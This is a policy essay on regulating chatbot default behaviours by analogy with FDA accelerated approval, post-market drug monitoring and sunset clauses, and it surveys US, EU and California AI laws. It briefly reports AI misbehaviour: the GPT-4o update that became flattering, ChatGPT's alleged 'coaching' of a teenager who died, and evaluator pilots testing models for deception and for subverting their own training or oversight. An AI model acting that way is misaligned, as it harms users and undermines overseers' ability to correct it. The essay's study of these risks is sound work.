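The FDA knew the result throughout the last four years, and spent them on review, argument and the hearing the company had a right to. The company had a strong interest in a long procedure because it could keep selling the drug in the meantime. Covis, which opposed the withdrawal, was the fifth company to hold the approval. It acquired the approval in March 2021, after the FDA had proposed withdrawing it.

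Biology explains little of the first eight years of delay. Researchers know the outcome of a pregnancy within months, and the company had begun enrolling women in 2009, before the approval. The trial took so long largely because doctors were already prescribing the treatment and few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited most participants abroad. When Covis offered to run another trial in 2022, the drug center similarly argued that a new placebo-controlled trial was infeasible while Makena remained approved, so the approval had made it harder to obtain the evidence it depended on.

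### The 2022 reforms

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA new powers over both kinds of delay. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It can also set enrollment targets, milestones and a completion date, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. If a company falls short, the FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure that gives the company a meeting and a written appeal instead of a full hearing like Makena's.

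The law did not define "underway". The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (January 2025) sets three conditions: the trial must have a target completion date consistent with diligent work, the company's progress must make that date believable, and enrollment must have started. Where patients would be hard to recruit or keep once the drug is on sale, the FDA may ask for full enrollment before approval. It may waive the requirement for some rare diseases.

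In practice the FDA has a lot of discretion. *When is a Confirmatory Trial “Underway” or Conducted with “Due Diligence” Enough* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) describes two decisions from early 2024. The FDA approved Amtagvi, a melanoma treatment, when the company had assigned five of a planned 670 patients to the confirmatory trial. A month later it turned down Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab because the main part of the drug's confirmatory trials had not begun.

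Starting the confirmatory trial early does seem to help. In data from Tibau and colleagues, approvals with a trial already running took a median of 2.8 years to convert, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But companies may start trials earlier for drugs they have more faith in, so requiring an early start may save less time than this gap suggests. That requirement would not have helped with Makena, whose trial was already running at approval. The power to demand full enrollment before approval could have helped, and so could the faster withdrawal procedure.

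### What an AI company would have permission to do

Accelerated approval relaxed a strict rule, and drug companies accept the duty to confirm in exchange for selling a drug before they finish its trials. An AI company can already change its chatbot's defaults without asking anyone, so provisional authorization would add a rule and give the company nothing in return. AI companies would probably accept it only if a law required it or if they were unusually worried about their own judgment.

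The "serious condition" test also doesn't fit AI defaults well. A warmer default doesn't treat an illness, and users already have the existing default. The case for acting early on thin evidence is strongest for changes intended to prevent serious harm, such as a new rule for how a chatbot responds to people in a suicidal crisis. A company should not wait three years for a trial before trying something better, but it should then have to find out whether the new rule helped.

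The permission also needs to cover something that lasts as long as the study. A company that releases a model about every two months would ship about 18 in the 3.1 years a typical cancer drug takes to convert to full approval, so permission for a single model would in practice lapse before anyone had results. Permission could last if it covered a behavior norm instead. For example, it might allow a chatbot, by default, to take the user's side in personal quarrels up to a set rate on a standard test, and each new model would have to score within that limit.

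Generic drugs offer a precedent for how several AI companies could share one permission for a norm and lose it together. A generic maker shows that its product matches the original and does not have to prove the benefit again. When the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena, the approvals of its generics ended too.

A norm is less precisely defined than a drug molecule. A newer model could take the user's side as often as the old one and still affect people more because it argues better, remembers their earlier quarrels or speaks in a human voice. The regulator would need a rule for when a model has changed too much for the old study to cover it. A new memory feature could reasonably count as such a change, but a faster version of the same model probably should not.

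### The confirmatory study and who pays for it

A drug trial usually has to show that the drug does good. For most value choices, the question would be whether the new default does harm, which calls for a *non-inferiority trial*. The regulator fixes in advance the largest worsening it would tolerate, called the margin, and the company passes if the trial rules out anything worse. With d for the estimated worsening and SE for its standard error, the test is

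d + 1.96 × SE < margin.

Suppose the outcome is loneliness after two years and the margin is 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the emotional-health difference that Kirk and colleagues found. The study then needs as many people as a panel designed to detect a difference of that size: 4,400 per group at the end and, assuming the Character.AI panel's dropout rate, nearly 12,000 at the start. The standard error is √(2/4,400), or about 0.021, and a default that does no harm has an 80% chance of passing.

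That is affordable. At a hypothetical $20 per questionnaire, eight questionnaires each for 24,000 people would cost less than $4 million, excluding staff costs. It would be harder to keep half of the participants on the old norm for two years while the underlying models change.

The type of trial also changes the company's incentives. Careless work tends to hide a benefit, which hurts a company that has to show one but can help a company in a non-inferiority trial. If participants in both groups drift to a rival's chatbot, or the questionnaires are too crude to register loneliness, the groups will look alike. The company should therefore not run the study itself, even if it pays for it. The regulator could also require a minimum amount of use and a questionnaire that has detected differences in loneliness before.

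A second difficulty is who would pay for confirmatory tests. Drug companies pay for confirmatory trials partly because patents and exclusive rights keep rivals out of their markets. An AI company couldn't get exclusive rights to a level of agreeableness, so the first to test one would pay for knowledge that its competitors could use for free. A levy on all large AI companies, spent by an independent body, would avoid this. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, likewise proposed mandatory industry fees to fund regulators and outside evaluators.

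Makena's most useful lesson for AI is that a company should set up the comparison group before general release, while the old default is still normal, because people who have grown used to the new one may refuse to go back. This is much easier for a chatbot than for a drug. The company can assign a random 1% of accounts to the old default on launch day, with the users' consent, and invite some of those users and some others to answer the questionnaires.

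The cancer drug record also suggests writing down what counts as confirmation. Otherwise a company could cite high user ratings after two years, much as some drug makers have won regular approval with more evidence of tumor shrinkage. But people who disagree about whether a chatbot should comfort or challenge its users will also disagree about which outcome and margin to choose. A regulator can impose a choice for one study, but it would do better to hold the debate in public before launch, when nobody yet knows which side the data will support.

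Even a well-run version would take three years, two for observation and one for analysis and procedure. That is close to the pace of cancer drugs and twice the 18-month deadline in the invented example at the start. The first users would bear the harm, and the result would come in time only for people who started using chatbots later, or for effects that build up over many years.

### Proposals to license AI

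Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency that would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, drew on the FDA's history in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It stressed that the power to refuse market entry makes companies produce evidence, and that the FDA evaluates products for effectiveness as well as safety. Effectiveness matters for value choices because a company that makes its chatbot warmer should be able to say what the warmth is good for.

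American policy has moved toward review before release, but for other reasons. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a voluntary framework that lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days, with a focus on cyberattack abilities and other security concerns. The order expressly creates no mandatory license. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners later that month, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

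Several observers think the label "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework, which left unclear even which models it covers.

Congress has considered firmer rules. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the bill would bar release only if a developer refused to take part or hand over information.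 A developer whose model tested badly could still release it. The bill would also create a feedback loop for the law itself by requiring the department to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including possible licensing requirements, and to update its advice every year.

Other proposals go further:

- Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.
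- Senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.
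- The Ban Superintelligence Act would come closest to full licensing. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, a category it could redefine as the technology improves. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

All of these were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI legislation. The Ban Superintelligence Act gained attention in November, after the midterm elections gave Democrats a majority, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

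These bills mostly target catastrophes, such as attacks on infrastructure or loss of control over a system. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to covering slow social harm, since its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A test before release could not detect such erosion, and the bill does not require developers to look for it afterwards.

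### Objections and replies

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several places where the analogy fits badly in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread beyond the people who use the system, and many companies share in building and deploying one. Authorizing a written norm reduces the first problem, as long as the norm comes with a test, but does little about the others. For example, a study of users misses harm to people who have never used a chatbot, as does a holdout group. Carpenter and Ezell thought that experience with other rules, along with better testing methods, could make approval workable.

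Requiring permission to change a norm does not have to delay a new model. A company could release a more capable model at once with the old level of agreeableness and ask separately for permission to change that level. This would avoid the usual complaint about licensing, which is that it takes too long. An earlier draft of Trump's order allowed the government up to 90 days for its review, longer than many models now stay current. The approach works only if capability and agreeableness can be separated. OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that they sometimes can't, since several changes that looked harmless combined to produce flattery. The test on each new model would have to catch such cases.

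Speech law is a bigger obstacle in the United States. Courts are very suspicious of *prior restraint*, government requirements to get permission before publishing. Whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech is contested. In May 2025, a federal judge in a lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that they did. If courts do protect them, a license for how a chatbot talks about politics would be hard to defend. A narrower duty to keep a comparison group and publish the results would be easier to defend because the company could still choose its norm. But the government would lose the power to withdraw permission, so pressure on the company would have to come from users, journalists and lawsuits.

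The president may not be able to set up such a system alone. An article in Just Security, an online journal on national security law, argues that courts would quickly block any permit requirement without a basis in statute. Another Just Security article objects that a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". If both are right, only Congress can create a real duty to confirm.

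The most serious worry is who would hold the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, warns that a government that vets models before release can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on its approval. The institute points to China, where the state decides which AI products people may use and what those products may say. The worry has already come up in the United States. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written after the Trump administration acted against Anthropic in June 2026, calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspects the government of using regulation to punish a company it disliked.

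Published criteria would limit this kind of abuse. The FDA has to specify the conditions of a confirmatory study by the date of approval, so outsiders can check whether it later held the company to them. No such check is possible for AI models, because the government has not published its framework for them. For a norm about flattery, a published outcome and margin might be enough protection. For a norm about political balance, officials could slant the choice of test itself, so it would be safer to leave the government out of the decision and require only that the company measure and disclose the results.

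Regulators can also be too weak. Companies know more about their products than the agency does, and customers who like a product will defend it. The FDA took about four years to remove Makena after a clear trial result, even though its own drug center had concluded that the drug carried risks and had no proven benefit. An agency that tried to withdraw a popular chatbot's personality would face far more users, most of whom would not feel harmed by it.

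## Post-market monitoring

A confirmatory study tests whether a drug does what its maker hoped, so it can easily miss a harm that nobody thought to look for. The trials before approval can miss it too. Most trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news service MDedge. If a harm affects none of 1,000 patients, the 3/n bound rules out only rates above about 1 in 330. Regulators therefore rely on post-market monitoring, which continues for as long as people use the drug.

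Downing and colleagues (2017) took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and tracked their safety until early 2017. They found that 32% had a later safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or an FDA safety communication (Brennan, 2017). Events were more common among psychiatric drugs and drugs with accelerated approval. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval (Fricker, ecancer). Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so monitoring usually led to a warning and the drug stayed on sale.

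By the definition Downing's team used, at most 12 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval (23%) had a safety event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a higher figure, with later safety actions for 69% of the drugs after a median of 2.2 years, because it also counts ordinary new warnings on the label, which made up most of the actions.

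### Waiting for reports and searching records

In *passive monitoring*, a regulator waits for people to report problems. American doctors, patients and drug companies send the FDA about two million reports a year. The method is cheap, covers everyone who takes a drug and can catch harms that no researcher would have guessed. But most side effects are never reported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and put the median share that go unreported at 94%. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

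In *active monitoring*, researchers search the records of a defined population, whether or not anyone suspected the drug of causing harm. The FDA's Sentinel System, which Congress ordered in 2007, does this with insurance claims and health records. The FDA sends a program to participating insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and send back mostly totals, so patients' files stay where they are.

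The two methods can disagree. The FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, in 2010 and soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Bleeding is an expected side effect of both dabigatran and warfarin, the older drug, but doctors had known about warfarin's risk for decades and seldom reported it. In 2012, researchers searched the records of Sentinel's pilot program and found no more bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, but they had not adjusted for differences between the two groups. The FDA did not get a reliable answer until 2014, three and a half years after approval, when its study of 134,000 Medicare patients adjusted for these differences. The study found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more bleeding in the gut.

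AI companies already receive passive reports through complaints, thumbs-down ratings and angry posts. These reports work well when the fault is visible in a reply, as it was with GPT-4o's flattery.

### Counting against an expected rate

A *signal* is a count that is higher than expected. Since reports don't show how many people took a drug, analysts compare its reports with those about other drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 2,000 of 200,000 reports about all other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* is

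(40 / 1,000) ÷ (2,000 / 200,000) = 4.

Analysts commonly investigate a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases. The ratio shows only that people report liver failure unusually often for this drug, and there may be an innocent explanation, as with dabigatran.

In active monitoring, researchers calculate the expected number of cases by multiplying the background rate by the number of users and the time they spend on the drug. Suppose a drug causes one extra case of illness a year among every 10,000 users. If researchers follow 100,000 users for a year, how easily they notice the 10 extra cases depends on how common the illness already is.

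| | Rare liver disease | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 1 | 1,000 |
| Extra cases the drug causes | 10 | 10 |
| Cases observed | 11 | 1,010 |
| Typical variation through luck | 1 | 32 |

The drug harms ten people in both cases, but only the liver disease stands out. Passive reporting makes the difference larger, because a doctor who sees a rare liver disease will wonder what the patient has been taking, but few would ask that about a heart attack in a 65-year-old smoker.

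Even a compulsory study reveals little if the expected rate of adverse events is unknown. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24 studies that companies had to run after launch, none of which had a comparison group. In one, 40% of patients had some adverse event, but there was no way to tell how many would have fallen ill anyway.

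### Vioxx and the problem of common harms

A well-known failure of drug monitoring involved heart attacks, a common illness. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4% of arthritis patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected people's hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial of whether it prevented growths in the colon, in which patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 person-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo.

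A doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra event every three years, too few to notice. But David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues (2005) used the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease across the United States.

Active monitoring could probably have found this sooner. By the formula used earlier for rollout stages, detecting the gap in the colon trial takes about 3,400 person-years in each group. Three months of records for 14,000 users and 14,000 similar patients would supply that. This assumes that the extra risk began at once, which researchers have disputed, and that enough similar patients could be found.

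Slow social effects resemble the heart attacks, since people lose touch with friends and become lonely for many ordinary reasons. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users would be lonely anyway and the chatbot raises this to 21%. Hardly any of the lonely users would complain to the company. Among a million users, 210,000 would be lonely instead of the expected 200,000, and chance would typically shift that number by only about 400. But nobody knows the expected share to within a percentage point. Survey results can differ by more than that depending on how the question is worded, and people who use chatbots may have been lonelier to begin with. A holdout group solves this by providing a direct measurement of the expected rate.

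Monitoring AI also differs from monitoring Vioxx because a health plan's records contain both the prescription and the heart attack, while an AI company's records contain only the conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure is useful for planning crisis support, but it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less suicidal, or whether people in distress simply confide in it.

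### What the law requires AI companies to monitor

The EU's AI Act and two California laws impose the monitoring duties most relevant to chatbots. The table gives the EU dates for high-risk systems, as amended in July 2026, from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Law | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitor systems in use and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |
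| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Report crisis referrals every year | 1 July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Assess risks to children before release and undergo independent audits | 1 July 2027, with first audits by 1 January 2029 |

The EU duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, follows a different reading of the amendment and lists the monitoring duties for some built-in systems as already in force.

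Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a company must "actively and systematically" collect data on a high-risk system's performance and check that it still complies with the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An ordinary chatbot is not on the list. Even a company selling exam-grading software would mostly check whether it still graded accurately and fairly, and would probably never ask whether pupils had stopped enjoying writing.

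The duty to report incidents covers events such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. A harm that builds up over two years may never look like an incident, and a company that doesn't check whether its system caused the harm is unlikely to find out.

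The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closest to covering slow social effects, because its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole". A company could therefore decide that a warmer default needs a long study, but the Act doesn't specifically require one.

SB 243, in force since January 2026, will require operators of companion chatbots to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. There is no expected rate to compare this count with. It could rise because an operator gained users, because its software got better at detecting distress, or because more users were in distress. Reporting referrals per active user for each model version would make the figures more informative.

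Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 after, in the words of the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, "coaching by ChatGPT". In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

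The law turns several value choices into legal rules that protect children. According to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026), companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, and must prevent flattery "disproportionate to the context". Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and reduce those it finds. An independent auditor must check compliance every two years.

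These checks have gaps where slow effects are concerned:

- The risk assessment covers psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable in a "reasonable child", which leaves out mild harm to many children and perhaps severe harm to unusually fragile ones.
- A modification counts as substantial if it materially changes "functionality or performance". A company could argue that a friendlier tone does neither, and OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle.
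- The auditor examines policies, safeguards and the company's tests of them. The law does not ask anybody to find out how children are doing after a year with the chatbot.
- Until 2032, companies with revenue under $500 million need no audit, although some of the most intimate companion apps come from small companies.

California is stricter than most states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common principles: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users, and restricting claims that the AI is a health professional. A company could satisfy all four without learning anything about long-term effects.

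### Who can see the data

Outsiders will learn little from the Californian audits. The company sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a "high-level" one. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Legislature analyzed, included a process for qualified researchers. In CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), business groups objected to this process and to much of the auditing, citing trade secrets and a shortage of competent auditors. The final law leaves the process out.

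Companies hold most of the evidence and decide which questions to study with it. Anthropic's study of disempowerment, for example, used conversations that no outside researcher could have obtained. Researchers without access rely on public collections of chats, which contain more casual and creative use than real traffic does.

According to Anthropic (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. The contracts let Anthropic review the results for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that could help people misuse Claude, but the teams could otherwise publish whatever they found.

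The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, such as legal or financial ones, in more than half of the conversations, which was more than earlier research had suggested. In the Oxford team's early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Both results describe only single conversations.

The pilot was slow and expensive, and its privacy safeguards made mistakes hard to catch. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the original conversations to check. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but outside researchers would have needed a privacy review for every attempt, which would have been impractical. They practiced on a public dataset instead, and some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations.

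### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

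In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors stated their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

The access still led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

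OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the assignments were narrow, that some assessors could talk freely only to pre-approved staff, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the program fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

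Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people spent four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Neither pilot concerns the slow effects of chatbots on their users, and neither is long enough to observe an effect that takes two years to develop.

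The arrangement could still be adapted to have an assessor verify that a company kept its holdout group intact, measured the outcomes it promised to measure, and did not drop unfavorable results. Trade secrets would be a weaker reason for redaction here, since learning that a default makes users lonelier would not help a rival build a more powerful model.

### Privacy and self-interest

More monitoring raises a privacy concern because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Sentinel and Anthropic's pilot both address this by running queries where the data is held and releasing only totals. This works for counting conversations, but detecting slow effects requires following the same person for months, which totals don't allow.

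A volunteer panel, like the one suggested for validating early indicators, would be a better answer if the company did not run all of it. The company would keep only the scores from the volunteers' chats. A separate research body would hold their answers about loneliness and friendships, match them to the scores by code number and publish only averages. Neither side would see both the conversations and the answers. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the results would need checking against the holdout group's overall usage.

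Privacy rules can also obstruct monitoring that would protect people. Adam's Law bars companies from using children's personal information except for listed purposes, which include protecting user safety. It is unclear whether a study of gradual dependence would qualify, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company against running one.

Companies also have a conflict of interest when they monitor themselves. Merck explained the heart attacks in 2000 in a way that favored its own product. Its scientists may have believed the explanation, but a placebo-controlled trial designed to test it would have settled the question sooner. An AI company that found rising loneliness among its heaviest users could similarly say that lonely people use chatbots more. That may well be true, so before it sees the data, the company should commit to a comparison that would test this explanation.

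Adam's Law addresses part of this conflict by barring auditors who have a financial stake in the company and banning payments that depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, who will hope for the next contract two years later. A regulator could assign auditors instead. Even then, auditors could examine only the evidence that exists. Companies must keep their audit documents for five years after they retire a chatbot, but nothing requires them to record how its young users fared.

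## Sunset clauses and mandatory review dates

A sunset clause forces someone to reconsider the rules that govern a product. Without one, researchers can monitor the product for years and nobody has to revisit those rules. English statutes contained sunset clauses by 1500, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), written for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad. In November 2026, New York attached a sunset clause to a ban on AI toys.

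### How expiry changes the default

A law with a sunset clause ends unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, while a law without one stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it. The difference matters most when lawmakers are divided, because either side can then usually block the other.

A US federal law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose that, five years after a law passes, each of the three has a 70% chance of favoring it, independently of the others. Without a sunset clause, the law ends only if all three oppose it, so its chance of surviving is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three favor it, so its chance is 0.7³, or about 34%. The real gap is smaller, because the three influence one another and Congress can override a veto.

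A sunset clause also means that whoever wants a rule or permission to continue has to organize to renew it. A law against chatbots that flatter their users would help many people a little, and most of them would never notice that it had lapsed, though a few companies would notice at once. A sunset on a rule that restrains AI companies therefore tends to favor the companies, while a sunset on a permission they hold tends to favor the public.

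Lawmakers can choose between several forms of the clause:

- **Full expiry:** This is the ordinary sunset clause, which applies whatever anyone has learned in the meantime.
- **Conditional expiry:** The rule ends unless an evaluation finds that it worked. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, point out that a good evaluation can either allow the legislature to renew the law or renew it automatically. If renewal is automatic, the evaluator in practice decides, so the choice of evaluator and test becomes very important.
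- **Review without expiry:** This is the review clause, under which the rule stays in force even if the evaluation is bad or never happens.

### Why legislators accept temporary laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen analyzed these clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). As Underhill and Ayres summarize his argument, a temporary law spreads the effort of passing legislation over time. For example, a permanent law might take its sponsors 10 units of political effort. A five-year version might take 6, because opponents resist it less, and renewing it another 6. The total of 12 is higher, but sponsors who give future effort half the weight of present effort would count it as 9, and they would avoid the second 6 if the law turned out to be a mistake. Gersen also argued that temporary laws help legislators correct errors and counteract a bias caused by fear of acting wrongly.

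There is some evidence that a time limit helps bills pass. In a sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel found that about 13% of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the others. Temporary bills may differ from permanent ones in other ways, so Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment.

Researchers recruited 1,639 US adults online in the fall of 2019 and had each read about one proposed law. The law concerned either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and came in a liberal, a conservative and a neutral version. It was randomly assigned no sunset, a five-year sunset, or a five-year sunset that would take effect unless the health department certified that the law had worked. That made 18 combinations, with about 90 people each.

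Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They raised support for the conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect and suggest that widespread use of sunsets could gradually shift legislation to the right. They warn that the political subgroups were too small for firm conclusions and that they did not correct for running many statistical tests. The participants were also not legislators.

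Another result was that an ordinary sunset clause made people more confident that the law would work, even though every version of the law, with or without a sunset, came with a study of its effects. An expiry date doesn't make a law more effective while it is in force, so it may give people false confidence in an untested rule.

### What happens when the date arrives

The most favorable evidence on sunset clauses comes from American states, many of which adopted laws in the 1970s and 1980s that made agencies expire unless legislators renewed them. Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt studied the states from 1963 to 2022 in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025). Quandt writes in a summary for the Archbridge Institute that adopting such a law is associated with a rise of about 27% in economic output per person within ten years.

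That estimate is extraordinarily large for laws that mostly made legislatures review agencies. It amounts to 2.4% of extra growth every year for a decade, which would more than double the usual American rate. When Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match for comparison, the average effect was much smaller, and some groups of states showed small or negative effects. Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, a policy think tank, and the summary recommends more sunsets. The gains leveled off about five years after adoption, perhaps because the first reviews removed the worst programs and agencies then learned how to survive later ones. Even if the whole effect were real, growth figures would not show whether reviews detect slow social harm.

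Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 12 states had given up sunset reviews, citing their cost, heavy lobbying, low public participation and disappointment at how few agencies they closed.

Molloy and colleagues found similar problems with emergency and terrorism laws. In 2006, only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing the law that let the British government restrict terrorism suspects' movements. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes considering whether to extend the law that replaced it for five years. The Coronavirus Act 2020 required a vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue, and members had 90 minutes to debate the first. The government had to report on the powers every two months, but Britain's equality regulator complained that the reports contained minimal detail.

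These are hard cases, because governments pass emergency laws quickly and keep much of the evidence secret. Reviewers of a chatbot law would face trade secrets instead. Molloy and colleagues also report a better result from Australia, where government regulations generally expire after ten years and a review judged the system effective overall.

When a rule must be reviewed but does not expire, the result depends even more on the reviewers. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that nine US federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases.

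### One law renewed, another lapsed

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, gave the government new surveillance powers. Sixteen sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times, but they lapsed in 2020 because Congress and the president could not agree on terms. The legal scholar Emily Berman, whom Molloy and colleagues quote, examined the debates on such laws and found that Congress had largely relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because it had failed to ask for better.

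Congress passed the federal assault weapons ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit and told the attorney general to study its effect on crime. But people could keep and resell the weapons and large magazines they already owned, so the supply shrank slowly. In 2004, researchers who had studied the ban for the Justice Department wrote that it was too early for a definitive judgment. The ban expired that September because Congress did not renew it.

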